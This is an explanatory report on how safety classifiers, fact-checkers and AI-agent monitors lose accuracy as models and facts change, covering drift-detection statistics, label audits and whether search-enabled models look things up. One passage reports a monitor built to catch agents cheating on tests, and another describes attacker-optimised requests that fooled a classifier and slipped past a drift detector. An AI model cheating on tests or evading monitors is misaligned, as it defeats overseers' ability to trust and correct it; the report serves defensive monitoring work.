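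A safety classifier can also fail even if people's requests stay the same. Reading another model's embeddings instead of the text itself saves compute, because the model has already produced them. But the classifier then depends on that model, and after the model is updated, it will apply rules it learned from the old embeddings to the new ones.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated this problem in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (March 2026). They converted 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, into embeddings with two of Alibaba's Qwen models. They trained a simple classifier on most of the embeddings and made small changes to the rest to imitate a model update.

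The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. The classifier began at 85% to 90%. The researchers then added random noise to each number in the embedding. Noise with a standard deviation below 0.01 lowered the AUC by less than 5%, but at 0.028 the AUC fell to 49.75%, so a small increase in noise took the classifier from working fairly well to performing at chance.

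The classifier's confidence scores gave little sign that it had become less accurate. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. When the classifier reported 90% confidence, it was right 56% of the time. The paper reports that 72% of the errors were made with confidence above 0.8, but two of its other figures imply that the share was closer to 80%.

The classifier's formula explains why confidence stays high. For an embedding z, it calculates a score s = w·z + b, where w and b are fixed during training. It then converts the score into a probability that the comment is toxic:

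p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

The classifier gives a probability near 1 when the score is far above zero and near 0 when it is far below. If an update adds a change ε to the embedding, the score changes by w·ε. This can turn a large positive score into a large negative one, which reverses the verdict without lowering the classifier's confidence. Confidence is low only when the score is close to zero, and the update has no tendency to move scores there.

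This explanation is more convincing than the paper's claim that tiny changes are enough to break a classifier. According to the paper, noise of 0.02 turns an embedding by about one degree. But one of the models has 896 numbers in each embedding, and noise of 0.02 in every one adds up to a change about 0.6 times the embedding's length (0.02 × √896), which turns it by roughly 30 degrees. By the same calculation, the noise of 0.01 that did little harm turns it by about 17 degrees, so the classifier seems considerably sturdier than the paper suggests.

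The paper also reports a similar collapse when the researchers added the same small change to every embedding, which is puzzling. With a classifier this simple, that should shift all the scores by nearly the same amount. The comments would stay in almost the same order, so the AUC should hardly change.

Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that training a model to follow instructions makes toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones. They compared a 0.6-billion-parameter model without such training to a 4-billion-parameter model with it, so the difference in size could explain the result.

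The biggest uncertainty is how much real updates change embeddings, which the researchers list as an open question. A minor update might do little damage, while a completely new model could make the old classifier useless. Either way, their recommendation to retrain the classifier with every model update is sensible. At a minimum, an operator should test the classifier on labelled examples before relying on it with a new model, because its confidence doesn't show whether it still works.

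### Monitors of AI agents

The same risk applies to some monitors of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers of monitoring the company uses for its internal agents. The first layer is activation probes, small classifiers that take as input the numbers the agent's model computes as it works. Later layers use a model to review the agent's behaviour and another agent to investigate. After an update to the agent's model, the reviewing model can still read the agent's actions, but a probe may need retraining before its output is meaningful.

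We found no study that tracked an agent monitor's accuracy over months, though one may exist. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks and also audits current traffic. The audits matter because the agent in a recorded incident may have changed since.

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on 25 expert interviews to consider more broadly how oversight might get worse as models advance. It offers useful expert opinion but doesn't measure how fast any monitor declines.

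In a separate evaluation, AISI used a monitor to detect agents that cheated on tests. Researchers revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then used cases of cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how much it missed. They still treat its count as a minimum because it may have missed other cases. Repeating that check every month, with newly identified cases from the agents then in use, would provide the missing evidence on whether the monitor falls behind as agents change. But it would be expensive, because people would have to keep finding misbehaviour that the monitor had missed.

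## Can the decline be detected before it does harm?

Finding a checker's mistakes by hand takes a lot of work, so operators look for easier warning signs. They can compare new inputs with old ones, estimate accuracy from the checker's own confidence, or count errors on cases that people have labelled. Methods that need no labels are quick and take little work, and they can detect a sudden wave of new attacks within a few dozen requests. But they can't detect stale knowledge when only the right answer has changed. Detecting that requires labelled cases, which usually arrive after the checker has already made some mistakes.

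### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test compares a sample of old cases with a sample of new ones and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs a single number for each case, such as the probability of harm that a safety classifier gives a request. For any value z, let F(z) be the share of cases that score z or lower. The test finds the largest gap between the old and new shares:

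D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose 80% of last year's requests scored 0.1 or lower, but only 65% of this month's did. If no other cutoff gives a larger gap, D is 0.15. With 100 cases in each sample, chance alone produces a gap of about 0.19 or more in 5% of comparisons, so 0.15 would not count as a change. With 1,000 cases in each, a gap of 0.06 would count.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare lists of numbers, such as embeddings. It uses a similarity function k, which is 1 for two identical cases and close to 0 for two very different ones:

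MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If nothing has changed, an old case resembles a new case about as much as it resembles another old one, and MMD² is close to zero. If the new cases form a cluster of their own, the average similarity between old and new cases falls and MMD² rises. To judge whether the result is significant, the operator repeatedly shuffles all the cases together, splits them into two groups, and recalculates MMD² to see how often a random split gives a value as high.

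The operator can also train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, using half of each sample for training and the other half for testing. If the classifier does no better than chance on the test half, it has found no difference. If it does better, a person can read the cases it rates as most likely to be new and see what has changed.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods on pictures of digits and everyday objects. They changed the data in ten ways, for example by adding noise to the pictures, rotating them or removing examples of one digit. The table shows how often each method detected the change.

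| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on an image classifier's outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The simplest method did best, and it uses scores that a safety classifier already produces. But small changes were hard to detect. When only 10% of the images had changed, the best method detected the change 25% of the time with 100 images and 54% of the time with 1,000.

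*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the scores of four safety classifiers. Each run began with 500 harmless requests and then switched to 300 that were mostly harmful. The detector compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with an equal number from the start of the run. All 800 runs set off an alarm, but in 106 of them the alarm came before the switch or also went off on a matching stream with no switch. The other 694 runs (86.8%) were clean detections. With the 100-score window, the average delay was about 40 requests.

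This was an easy test, because a sudden switch from harmless to harmful requests changes the scores a lot even if the classifier judges every request correctly. A slow trickle of new cases is harder to detect. In the paper's simulation of a constant trickle, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reached an 80% detection rate only when new cases made up at least 20% of traffic. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, reached that rate at 4%, after about 930 requests. But the paper reports conflicting evidence for CUSUM on more varied traffic.

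A test on a classifier's scores is weakest when the classifier is confidently wrong, because it then scores harmful requests like harmless ones. The same paper collected 22 requests that an attacker's program had optimised to fool one of the classifiers. The classifier scored most of them at about 0.01, similar to its scores for harmless requests, and the detector missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs.

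### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Input tests can show that something has changed, but not how accuracy has changed. Some methods try to estimate accuracy from the checker's confidence. The simplest uses average confidence as the estimate, which works only if confidence matches accuracy on the new cases. In the embedding experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, this method would have estimated accuracy at 73% when it was actually 51.7%.

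A slightly better method, difference of confidence, starts from the accuracy measured on old labelled cases and subtracts any fall in average confidence. If accuracy was 90% and average confidence has dropped from 95% to 91%, the new estimate is 86%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works as follows:

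1. Measure the checker's accuracy on old labelled cases. Suppose it is right on 900 of 1,000.
2. Choose a confidence threshold that exactly 900 of those cases exceed. They need not be the same 900 that the checker got right.
3. Count how many new, unlabelled cases exceed the same threshold. If 840 of 1,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 84%.

On Amazon reviews, ATC's estimates were off by an average of 1.6 percentage points. On toxic comments, they were off by about 7 points, compared with 11 for the two simpler methods. On images of unfamiliar subtypes, such as new breeds within a known kind of animal, the average error ranged from about 7 to 18 points. New subtypes are probably the closest match to what an ageing checker faces, and average errors of 7 points or more are too large to detect a five-point fall reliably.

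Confidence-based estimates of accuracy also tend to err in the dangerous direction. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, points out that they are typically too high when right answers change, because the checker's confidence no longer matches how often it is right.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, trained small estimators to predict whether a safety classifier's verdict was wrong under the operator's policy. The estimators were trained on labelled examples and use the classifier's internal values instead of its final confidence. One predicts misses among "safe" verdicts, and the other predicts false alarms among "unsafe" verdicts. The method raises an alert when the estimators predict errors more often than they did on normal traffic.

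The experiment used Llama Guard 3 and ten categories of harm that the estimators had not seen in training. In each run, the new category's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 cases. The estimators raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. A simpler method, an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's scores, also detected the change in all 100 runs, but slightly later, at a median share of 13.4%. It raised no false alarms on 90 unchanged streams, while the estimators raised 14.

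Even these successful detections came late. On that schedule, the new category's share reaches 11.5% about 7,300 cases after the attack begins, when roughly 420 cases from that category have arrived. By the time the share reaches 13.4%, about 570 have arrived. The classifier would have blocked many of them, but some of the rest would have done harm before anyone knew there was a problem.

### Why these methods can't detect a changed answer

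A short argument shows that no improvement in these detectors can solve the whole problem:

1. A fixed checker computes its verdict and its confidence from the input. Its knowledge doesn't change.
2. If the mix of inputs stays the same, the mix of verdicts and confidence scores therefore stays the same too.
3. A test on inputs, verdicts or confidence then has the same kind of data before and after the change, so any alarm it raises is a coincidence.
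4. Accuracy also depends on the right answers. If those have changed, accuracy can fall while everything the test measures stays the same.

Suppose a fact-checker receives the claim "Janet Yellen chairs the Federal Reserve" 20 times a week and labels it true with 97% confidence each time. After Jerome Powell takes over in February 2018, people keep submitting the claim at the same rate, and the checker keeps labeling it true with 97% confidence, though it is now wrong every time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects no difference between the two periods, and ATC's estimate of accuracy doesn't change.

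In practice, the handover would also bring many new claims about Powell, and an input test might react to those. But the new name would then trigger the alarm, not the wrong verdicts about Yellen. If a law or a company's policy changes with little public discussion, there may be no such increase in claims. In the RedNote moderation study, for example, a policy revision changed the labels but not the posts, so a test comparing the posts before and after would have found no difference.

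Garg and colleagues proved a more general version of this. Even with perfect knowledge of the old cases, the old answers and the new cases, nobody can work out a classifier's accuracy on the new cases without an assumption that determines the new answers. Such an assumption might be that the right answer to any given case has stayed the same, but when the concern is stale knowledge, the operator needs to find out whether that is true.

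Solozobov saw the same limit in an experiment on about 590,000 card transactions. His detector combined several signals that need no labels and caught every change that affected the inputs. It caught nothing when he changed which transactions counted as fraud but left their features alone.

### Alarms about harmless changes

Input tests can also raise an alarm when a monitor's accuracy hasn't declined. Suppose a new film has an invented word as its title, and thousands of people argue about it. The comments reaching a toxicity monitor now contain a word that wasn't in its training data, so an input test raises an alarm. But people are still rude in the usual ways, and the monitor is as accurate as before. *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (2022) points out that changing a feature that is pure noise changes the inputs but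 gives no reason to expect the model to perform worse.

Rabanser and colleagues found harmless changes in real data. They trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. Their methods detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate. They also found a harmless difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. A difference that large between the two sets had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of arising by luck.

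Collecting more data makes false alarms more likely. With 10,000 cases in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flags a gap of about 0.02 between the two cumulative distributions, and real traffic probably varies by that much between a weekday and a weekend. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* reports that the false-alarm rate was 5.4 times higher on harmless traffic from five sources, unless the operator reset the alarm threshold using similarly varied traffic.

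Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. An operator takes the cases that the old-versus-new classifier rates most likely to be new, asks people to label them, and checks the model's accuracy on those cases. In their experiments, people had to label only 0.1% to 1% of the cases. Because the method picks the strangest cases, it may exaggerate the fall in overall accuracy, but it is a good way to decide whether to investigate an alarm further.

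### DriftGuard's several monitors

*DriftGuard*, published in June 2026, tries to avoid both kinds of error by running several monitors side by side on a system that moderates toxic comments. An alarm from any one of them triggers an update. The monitors track:

- Overall change in the text, measured by how often short sequences of letters occur in old and new comments.
- Attacks on people's identity, using human annotations where they exist.
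- The model's uncertainty, which is highest when it gives a comment a 50% chance of being toxic.
- Predicted toxicity, both the average probability and the share of comments that the model labels toxic.
- Missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments.

The researchers tested the system on two kinds of change. In the first, they trained a model on earlier data from Civil Comments and tested it on comments from 2017. In the second, they trained a model on a standard set of toxic comments and tested it on DynaHate, a collection designed to be hard for hate-speech classifiers. The table shows how much each measure changed, with alarms in bold.

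| Monitor | Needs human labels | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall change in text | No | 0.0775 | 0.2796 |
| Rate of identity attacks | Yes | **+0.0325** | no annotations |
| Average identity-attack score | Yes | **+0.0313** | no annotations |
| Uncertainty | No | +0.0065 | **+0.2188** |
| Average predicted toxicity | No | −0.0007 | **+0.1409** |
| Share predicted toxic | No | −0.0011 | **+0.1653** |
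| Missed toxic comments | Yes | **+0.0123** | **+0.1311** |

The overall text monitor never reached its threshold of 0.30, even on DynaHate, where the model was right only 56% of the time. A threshold of 0.25 would have flagged DynaHate but still missed the change in Civil Comments, so tuning the threshold alone would not have fixed the monitor.

The paper concludes that several monitors are better than one. Its results also show that, on Civil Comments, only monitors that relied on human labels or annotations raised an alarm. The paper suggests that a live system could replace missing labels with delayed reviews, disagreement between models or lists of risky words, but it didn't test any of these.

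After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains a small part of the model on 800 recent labelled comments. It aims for 280 toxic comments and 200 identity attacks that the model is likely to miss, 200 harmless comments that the model is likely to flag, and 120 comments on which the model is uncertain. The researchers compared this selection with 800 comments chosen at random, half toxic and half harmless.

| Test set | Update | Toxic comments caught | Accuracy |
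|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | None | 84.5% | 81.5% |
| Civil Comments | Random comments | 85.0% | 82.4% |
| Civil Comments | Selected comments | 87.8% | 83.3% |
| DynaHate | None | 71.1% | 55.7% |
| DynaHate | Random comments | 81.7% | 58.6% |
| DynaHate | Selected comments | 85.2% | 60.1% |

Selecting the comments helped by about three points on both test sets. The paper also reports the share of all comments that were toxic and missed, but these figures don't fit the reported shares of toxic comments caught. Random selection appears to do better on this measure, with 5.0% against 6.1% on Civil Comments and 7.9% against 8.1% on DynaHate. All the models were tested on the same comments, so a model that catches more of the toxic ones must miss fewer. Calculating from the share caught gives about 7.5% and 10.1% for random selection, which would make the selected comments better on this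 measure too.

The gain over no update is harder to interpret. The researchers set each model's threshold for calling a comment toxic to catch about 85% of toxic comments. They tuned the original model's threshold on old data but the updated models' thresholds on recent data, so some of the improvement may come from the new thresholds rather than the retraining.

On DynaHate, the updated model caught more hate partly by flagging more comments of every kind. The reported figures imply that its false-alarm rate rose from about 63% to 71%. Its accuracy of 60% is only a little better than the roughly 55% it would have scored by flagging every comment. On Civil Comments, the false-alarm rate stayed at about 21%, so the update seems to have been a real improvement there.

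### Counting labelled errors

When labels are available, an operator can simply watch the error rate. The difficulty is deciding when a rise is more than bad luck. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) does this with a running total. After i labelled cases with an error rate of pᵢ, the standard deviation is

sᵢ = √[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ÷ i]

DDM records the values of pᵢ and sᵢ at the point where their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It then applies two rules:

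- Warning: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min
- Drift: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

The operator starts saving cases at the warning and retrains on them if the drift signal follows.

Suppose a checker has an error rate of 10% over 1,000 labelled cases, so s_min is about 0.95 percentage points. The rate then jumps to 15%. On average, the warning comes about 250 labelled cases after the jump, and the drift signal about 700 cases after it. If the checker had been stable for 10,000 cases before the jump, the drift signal would take about 1,400 cases, because the longer record dilutes the new errors. DDM is therefore slower to detect a sudden jump like this in a checker that has worked well for a long time, unless the operator restarts the count now and then.

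ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids this by discarding old results. It keeps a window of recent verdicts, each marked right or wrong, and tries different ways of cutting the window into an older part and a newer part. If the parts contain n₀ and n₁ cases, it signals a change when their error rates differ by more than

ε = √[(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4(n₀ + n₁) ÷ δ) ÷ 2]

where δ sets how much risk of a false alarm the operator accepts. ADWIN then drops the older part. The window grows while the checker is stable, which makes small changes easier to detect, and shrinks after a change.

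The formula sets a high threshold because ADWIN makes many comparisons. With δ at 0.05 and 1,000 cases in each part, it detects only differences of at least about 11 points. Common versions use a tighter formula that suits low error rates better, but they still need thousands of labels to detect a five-point change.

Few operators have that many labels, or get them in time. Solozobov notes that banks learn which card payments were fraudulent only days or weeks later, when customers complain. A safety classifier's own verdicts can make labels even scarcer. Nobody sees what a blocked request would have led to, and the operator may not learn that the classifier passed a harmful request unless someone reports the result.

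There is also little evidence about how well these detectors work in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Only nine evaluated it in live use, and 45 offered no formal evaluation.

### How many labels an audit needs

An operator who can't wait for labels to arrive can pay for an audit. People label a random sample of recent cases without seeing the checker's verdicts, and the operator compares their labels with the verdicts. The labellers should look up current facts, because their memory can be out of date too.

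The size of the sample depends on how small a fall the operator wants to detect. Suppose that accuracy at release was p₀ and the operator wants to know if it has fallen to p₁. The standard formula is

n = [(z_α × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

For a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting only falls in accuracy, z_α is 1.645. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, z_β is 0.842. A fall from 90% to 85% then needs

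n = [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 252

or about 250 labelled cases. The operator concludes that the checker has got worse if its accuracy in the sample is below about 87%. Smaller falls need far larger samples:

| Fall in accuracy | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | about 70 |
| 90% to 85% | about 250 |
| 90% to 88% | about 1,500 |

These numbers assume that the operator knows the original 90% precisely. If that figure also comes from a sample, detecting a fall to 85% takes about 540 cases in each sample. An operator who runs the test every week should expect two or three false alarms a year, since 5% of 52 is 2.6.

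A random sample of 250 requests is almost useless for measuring accuracy on a rare kind of request. If requests about a certain weapon make up 1% of traffic, the sample will contain two or three of them. If the monitor's accuracy on those requests falls from 90% to 50%, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, and detecting that drop would take about 35,000 labels. Collecting 250 weapon requests by random sampling would mean sampling about 25,000 requests. Searching the traffic for weapon requests and labeling 250 of them separately takes much less work.

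The search has to be independent of the monitor, though, because labelling only the requests that the monitor flagged can reveal false alarms but not misses. A search by keywords or with another model can find misses, but it will overlook requests disguised in unfamiliar ways, so the result may make the monitor look better than it is.

Sandoval and Topcu ran into this limit. They tested each attempted repair on a separate set of 300 labelled cases, but their estimates of the share of harmful cases the system caught still had a standard error of 3 to 7 percentage points. Only the harmful cases in a sample count towards that estimate. If the system catches 80% of them, a standard error of 5 points corresponds to 64 harmful cases.

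Their system also audits only after an alarm. When they ran several attacks in succession, adding each one to the system's baseline of normal traffic, two later attacks set off no alarm. Those two were never audited, so there were no labels to show whether they had done any harm. An operator should therefore audit on a fixed schedule as well as after alarms.

Another model can provide some of the labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combined a few human labels with many from a language model to monitor a deployed question-answering model. This significantly shortened the average time to an alarm, and more accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates. The usual method estimates the error rate from the model's labels, then corrects it by the average difference between human and model labels on the cases that have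 both. A labelling model with the same outdated knowledge as the checker would make the same mistakes, so detecting them would depend mostly on the human labels.

### Regularly renewed questions

Audits measure accuracy on the cases a checker receives, but someone has to establish the right answer to each one. An operator can also write test cases with known answers. For example, staff could write 50 true and 50 false claims each month about that month's events, then run the checker on these and on the sets from earlier months. No published study appears to have tested this way of monitoring a checker, but Pęzik and colleagues used similar weekly news questions to estimate training cutoffs.

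The false claims need to be plausible, because a checker can reject absurd ones without knowing anything about the event. The set should also include questions whose answers have not changed for years. If the checker's scores fall on both kinds, the new questions may be harder, or something other than stale knowledge may have gone wrong. The operator has to keep writing new questions, since a model trained later may have seen the old ones.

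A checker that works from memory is expected to score poorly on last month's events, so how it fails is more useful to know than the score. A checker that answers "unknown" is safer than one that rejects every new name, and the operator can use this difference to decide which cases to send to a person. Questions about recently replaced facts, such as who holds an office, are particularly valuable because they test for the change that input tests and confidence estimates can't detect.

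Some changes, such as the German rule on tenants' emails or a revision of a company's own moderation policy, have a date that the operator knows in advance. The operator can then write test cases under the new rule and run the checker on them to find the problem before it affects any users.

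## Do models with search look things up when they need to?

An operator can connect a checker whose knowledge is old to a search engine, but this helps only if the checker uses it. Recent models with search nearly always find the new answer when a question names the fact that has changed, but they often don't search when a request merely depends on that fact. Most of the evidence comes from models answering questions, and only a few studies test models that check someone else's text.

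### How a search-backed checker works

A checker with search typically splits a text into claims, decides which ones to look up, writes search queries, reads the results and gives a verdict on each claim. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, built a judge of this kind to find hallucinations, meaning claims without support, in answers about law, research papers and medical guidelines. The answers had to cite sources. The judge works in four steps:

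1. A language model extracts individual claims from the answer, each with its citation.
2. For each claim, a planner (also a language model) writes a search query and receives five possible sources. If they aren't enough to settle the claim, it refines the query and searches again, up to five times in total.
3. At each round, the system chooses up to two web pages and one PDF to read in full. It then picks out the passages closest to the claim, about 1,500 words at most.
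4. A judging model decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either test fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. If the judging model can't decide, another model with web search takes over.

Reading whole documents matters because a model can cite a real source for a claim the source doesn't contain. On the research questions, giving Claude Opus 4.5 web search cut its share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the cited source still failed to support 29.5% of its claims. SAFE, an earlier checker, runs five searches per claim but receives only short search-engine snippets, so it can miss support deep inside a document.

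Two postgraduate students labelled about 120 claims by hand. The new judge agreed with them on whether the source supported the claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE and 84.9% for a ready-made OpenAI model with web search. The OpenAI model cost about three times as much as the new judge. The gap in agreement between those two is only about four claims.

For these three subjects, the judge must send every claim to the search engine, and the planner decides only when to stop. This prevents the judge from approving a claim just because it matches an old memory. However, the judge does grounded checking, so an answer that accurately reports a withdrawn medical guideline would pass. The research questions used to test it also come from papers published up to 2023, so its agreement with the students doesn't show how well it handles new facts.

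Fan and colleagues check programming answers by giving the whole answer to GPT-5-mini with web search and asking it to find packages, versions and functions that don't exist. BugBot had a similar task when it rejected the name of a new Claude model. GPT-5-mini seems to choose what to look up, so it could make the same mistake when an unfamiliar name looks so wrong that it doesn't search.

### From searching every time to choosing when

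*FreshLLMs* (Vu and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on this problem, introduced FreshQA, one of the datasets in the answer-key experiments. According to *BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026), FreshQA has 600 questions written like search queries, and its maintainers recheck the answers every week. *FreshLLMs* also proposed search prompting, which adds search-engine results to the model's prompt. Later benchmarks update their answers automatically, for instance by comparing successive copies of Wikipedia.

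Early retrieval systems searched once for every question, using the question itself as the query. Later methods made searching optional. FLARE, from 2023, has the model draft its next sentence and searches if the model's confidence in the draft is low. Self-RAG, from 2024, trains the model to decide at each step whether it needs to retrieve anything. Current AI agents decide when to search, what to search for and when to stop.

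Optional search saves time and money, but it depends on the model detecting that it might be wrong. A fact-checker still confident that Janet Yellen chairs the Federal Reserve would not look this up under a rule like FLARE's.

### The denial of Maduro's capture

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, recounts how the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about the capture within hours. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. The model behind it had a training cutoff of September 2024, and WIRED called such errors "expected behavior" for tools with a cutoff.

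The Tow Center disagreed. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff alone can't explain both answers. The Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when to search. Searching costs money and slows the reply, so chatbots use automatic routing to decide which questions need a search. The companies don't disclose how the routing works.

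The argument is convincing about the cutoff, but it can't show exactly what went wrong on 3 January. The raid had far more coverage two days later, and OpenAI may have adjusted the routing in the meantime. Asking the same question many times within an hour would have been a better test of inconsistency. A journalist at Republic World (2026) also asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok about the capture and found most of them accurate.

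Perplexity's product promises content from the web in real time, but its answer to WIRED's reporters was that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation. A company spokesman said that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computing power on it. The flag may have kept the system from finding the news that would have answered the question.

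WIRED asked the chatbots questions rather than giving them text to review, but both rejected a true premise, which would be a false alarm if a fact-checker did it. CJR argues that wording like Perplexity's does extra harm because it can persuade users that someone has misled them.

### Changes that the request doesn't mention

Unlike the question about Maduro's capture, the requests Phukan and colleagues tested didn't mention the change that affected the answer. In one example, they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for a five-day itinerary in Normandy. It suggested an afternoon at the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027. When they asked the model about the museum's status, it found the closure and changed its recommendation.

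The benchmark uses 2,078 deaths of public figures and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026. The latest cutoff reported by the eight models' developers is January 2026, though four developers report none. For each event, a language model wrote five indirect questions. One asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword for a book on programming languages. Tony Hoare would have been an obvious choice before his death in March 2026. The matching direct question is whether Hoare is alive.

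The researchers kept an indirect question for a model only if the model recommended the affected person all three times it was asked with search turned off. Its built-in knowledge therefore probably didn't include the change. If the model leaves the person out when search is on, its search probably turned up what happened. An answer that mentions Hoare's work still counts as right if it doesn't treat him as available to write the foreword.

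The models answered up to 200 questions of each kind, both with their developers' own search tools and in a common set-up that recorded every query. In the common set-up, the prompt included the current date, the model's cutoff (January 2026 for models without a reported one), and an instruction to search before answering if a fact might have changed since the cutoff. The table shows the share of right answers in this set-up. At the low setting, most of the models did no extended reasoning.

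| Model | Deaths, direct, high reasoning | Deaths, indirect, low reasoning | Deaths, indirect, high reasoning | Offices, indirect, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.0% | 26.5% | 60.0% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 35.5% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100% | 31.0% | 77.5% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 77.5% | 84.0% | 93.0% |
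| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | no result | 78.0% | 92.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 66.5% | 86.5% | 93.5% |

All eight models were explicitly told to search, but they still did worse on the indirect questions. At the high setting, the median gap between direct and indirect questions was 21.8 points for deaths and 8.2 for offices. In the developers' own tools, which are closer to what users experience, the median gap was 27.5 points for deaths and 15.0 for offices. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check officeholders more readily because officeholders change routinely.

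### Why the models missed the changes

Most failures involving a person's death happened because the model never checked whether the person had died. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the model ran no search or searched only for other things in at least three-quarters of these failures. When a gallery wanted to commission a veteran British artist known for iPad landscapes, Qwen3.7-Max ran four searches, including one about David Hockney's iPad pictures. It never checked whether Hockney was alive, and recommended him although he had died in June 2026.

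Claude Opus 4.7 scored lowest on the questions about deaths because it often didn't search. It ran no search for 68% of the questions at the low setting and 23% at the high setting, while no other model skipped searching on more than 8% at the high setting. When it searched at least twice, it answered almost 80% of the questions correctly, about the same as the other models.

Gemini's results on a set of questions common to five models show how little luck helped. At the low setting, Gemini searched on 43.5% of the questions about deaths and got 80.5% of those right. If it had been wrong every time it didn't search, its overall score would be

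0.435 × 0.805 ≈ 35.0%

Its actual score was 35.5%, so it almost never avoided the outdated recommendation without searching.

Searching badly caused some of the other failures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was considering the hot-rod pioneer Ed Iskenderian as a guest curator and searched for "Ed Iskenderian alive 2025". He had died in February 2026, and the results described his earlier birthdays. The prompt had given the current date, but the model put the previous year in its query, which probably contributed to the failure. GLM-5.1's search did return a report that the former quarterback Craig Morton had died, but the model recommended him anyway.

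More reasoning helped mainly by making the models search. On questions about deaths, moving from the low to the high reasoning setting reduced failures without a relevant search by an average of 28.9 points and raised accuracy by 28.1 points. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose the most, from 35.5% to 94.5%, and it ran a median of 16 queries per question at the high setting. An operator who checks millions of messages may not want to pay for that many queries.

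These failure rates don't apply to ordinary requests, because the researchers chose questions that each model would get wrong from memory, and most requests don't depend on a recent death. The benchmark is better evidence of how models behave when they need to search but nothing in the request indicates it.

### What a claim-by-claim checker could overlook

The models in this benchmark were making recommendations, and a checker that reviews someone else's text has an easier task when the text states the outdated fact outright. For example, the claim "Janet Yellen chairs the Federal Reserve" is close to a direct question, and a checker that searches for it should find the right answer.

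But much of what a text depends on never appears as a claim. An itinerary that includes the Bayeux museum depends on the museum being open, but doesn't state that it is. A checker might extract the claim that the museum displays the tapestry, look it up and approve it. Even a judge that searches for every claim, like the one in *HALLUHARD*, would miss the museum's closure, because its list of claims wouldn't include that the museum is open. Adding assumptions to the list might fix this, but it would add many searches.

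Phukan and colleagues consider a similar remedy for agents, which is to tell the model to verify the facts its answer relies on before finishing. They expect this to help but didn't test it. The number of checks could grow quickly, because the model must replace each candidate that fails and then check the replacement. They suggest first checking the assumptions that are likely to have changed and those the answer depends on most. A checker's operator could start with a fixed rule, such as always searching when a text names an officeholder, a product version or a legal requirement.

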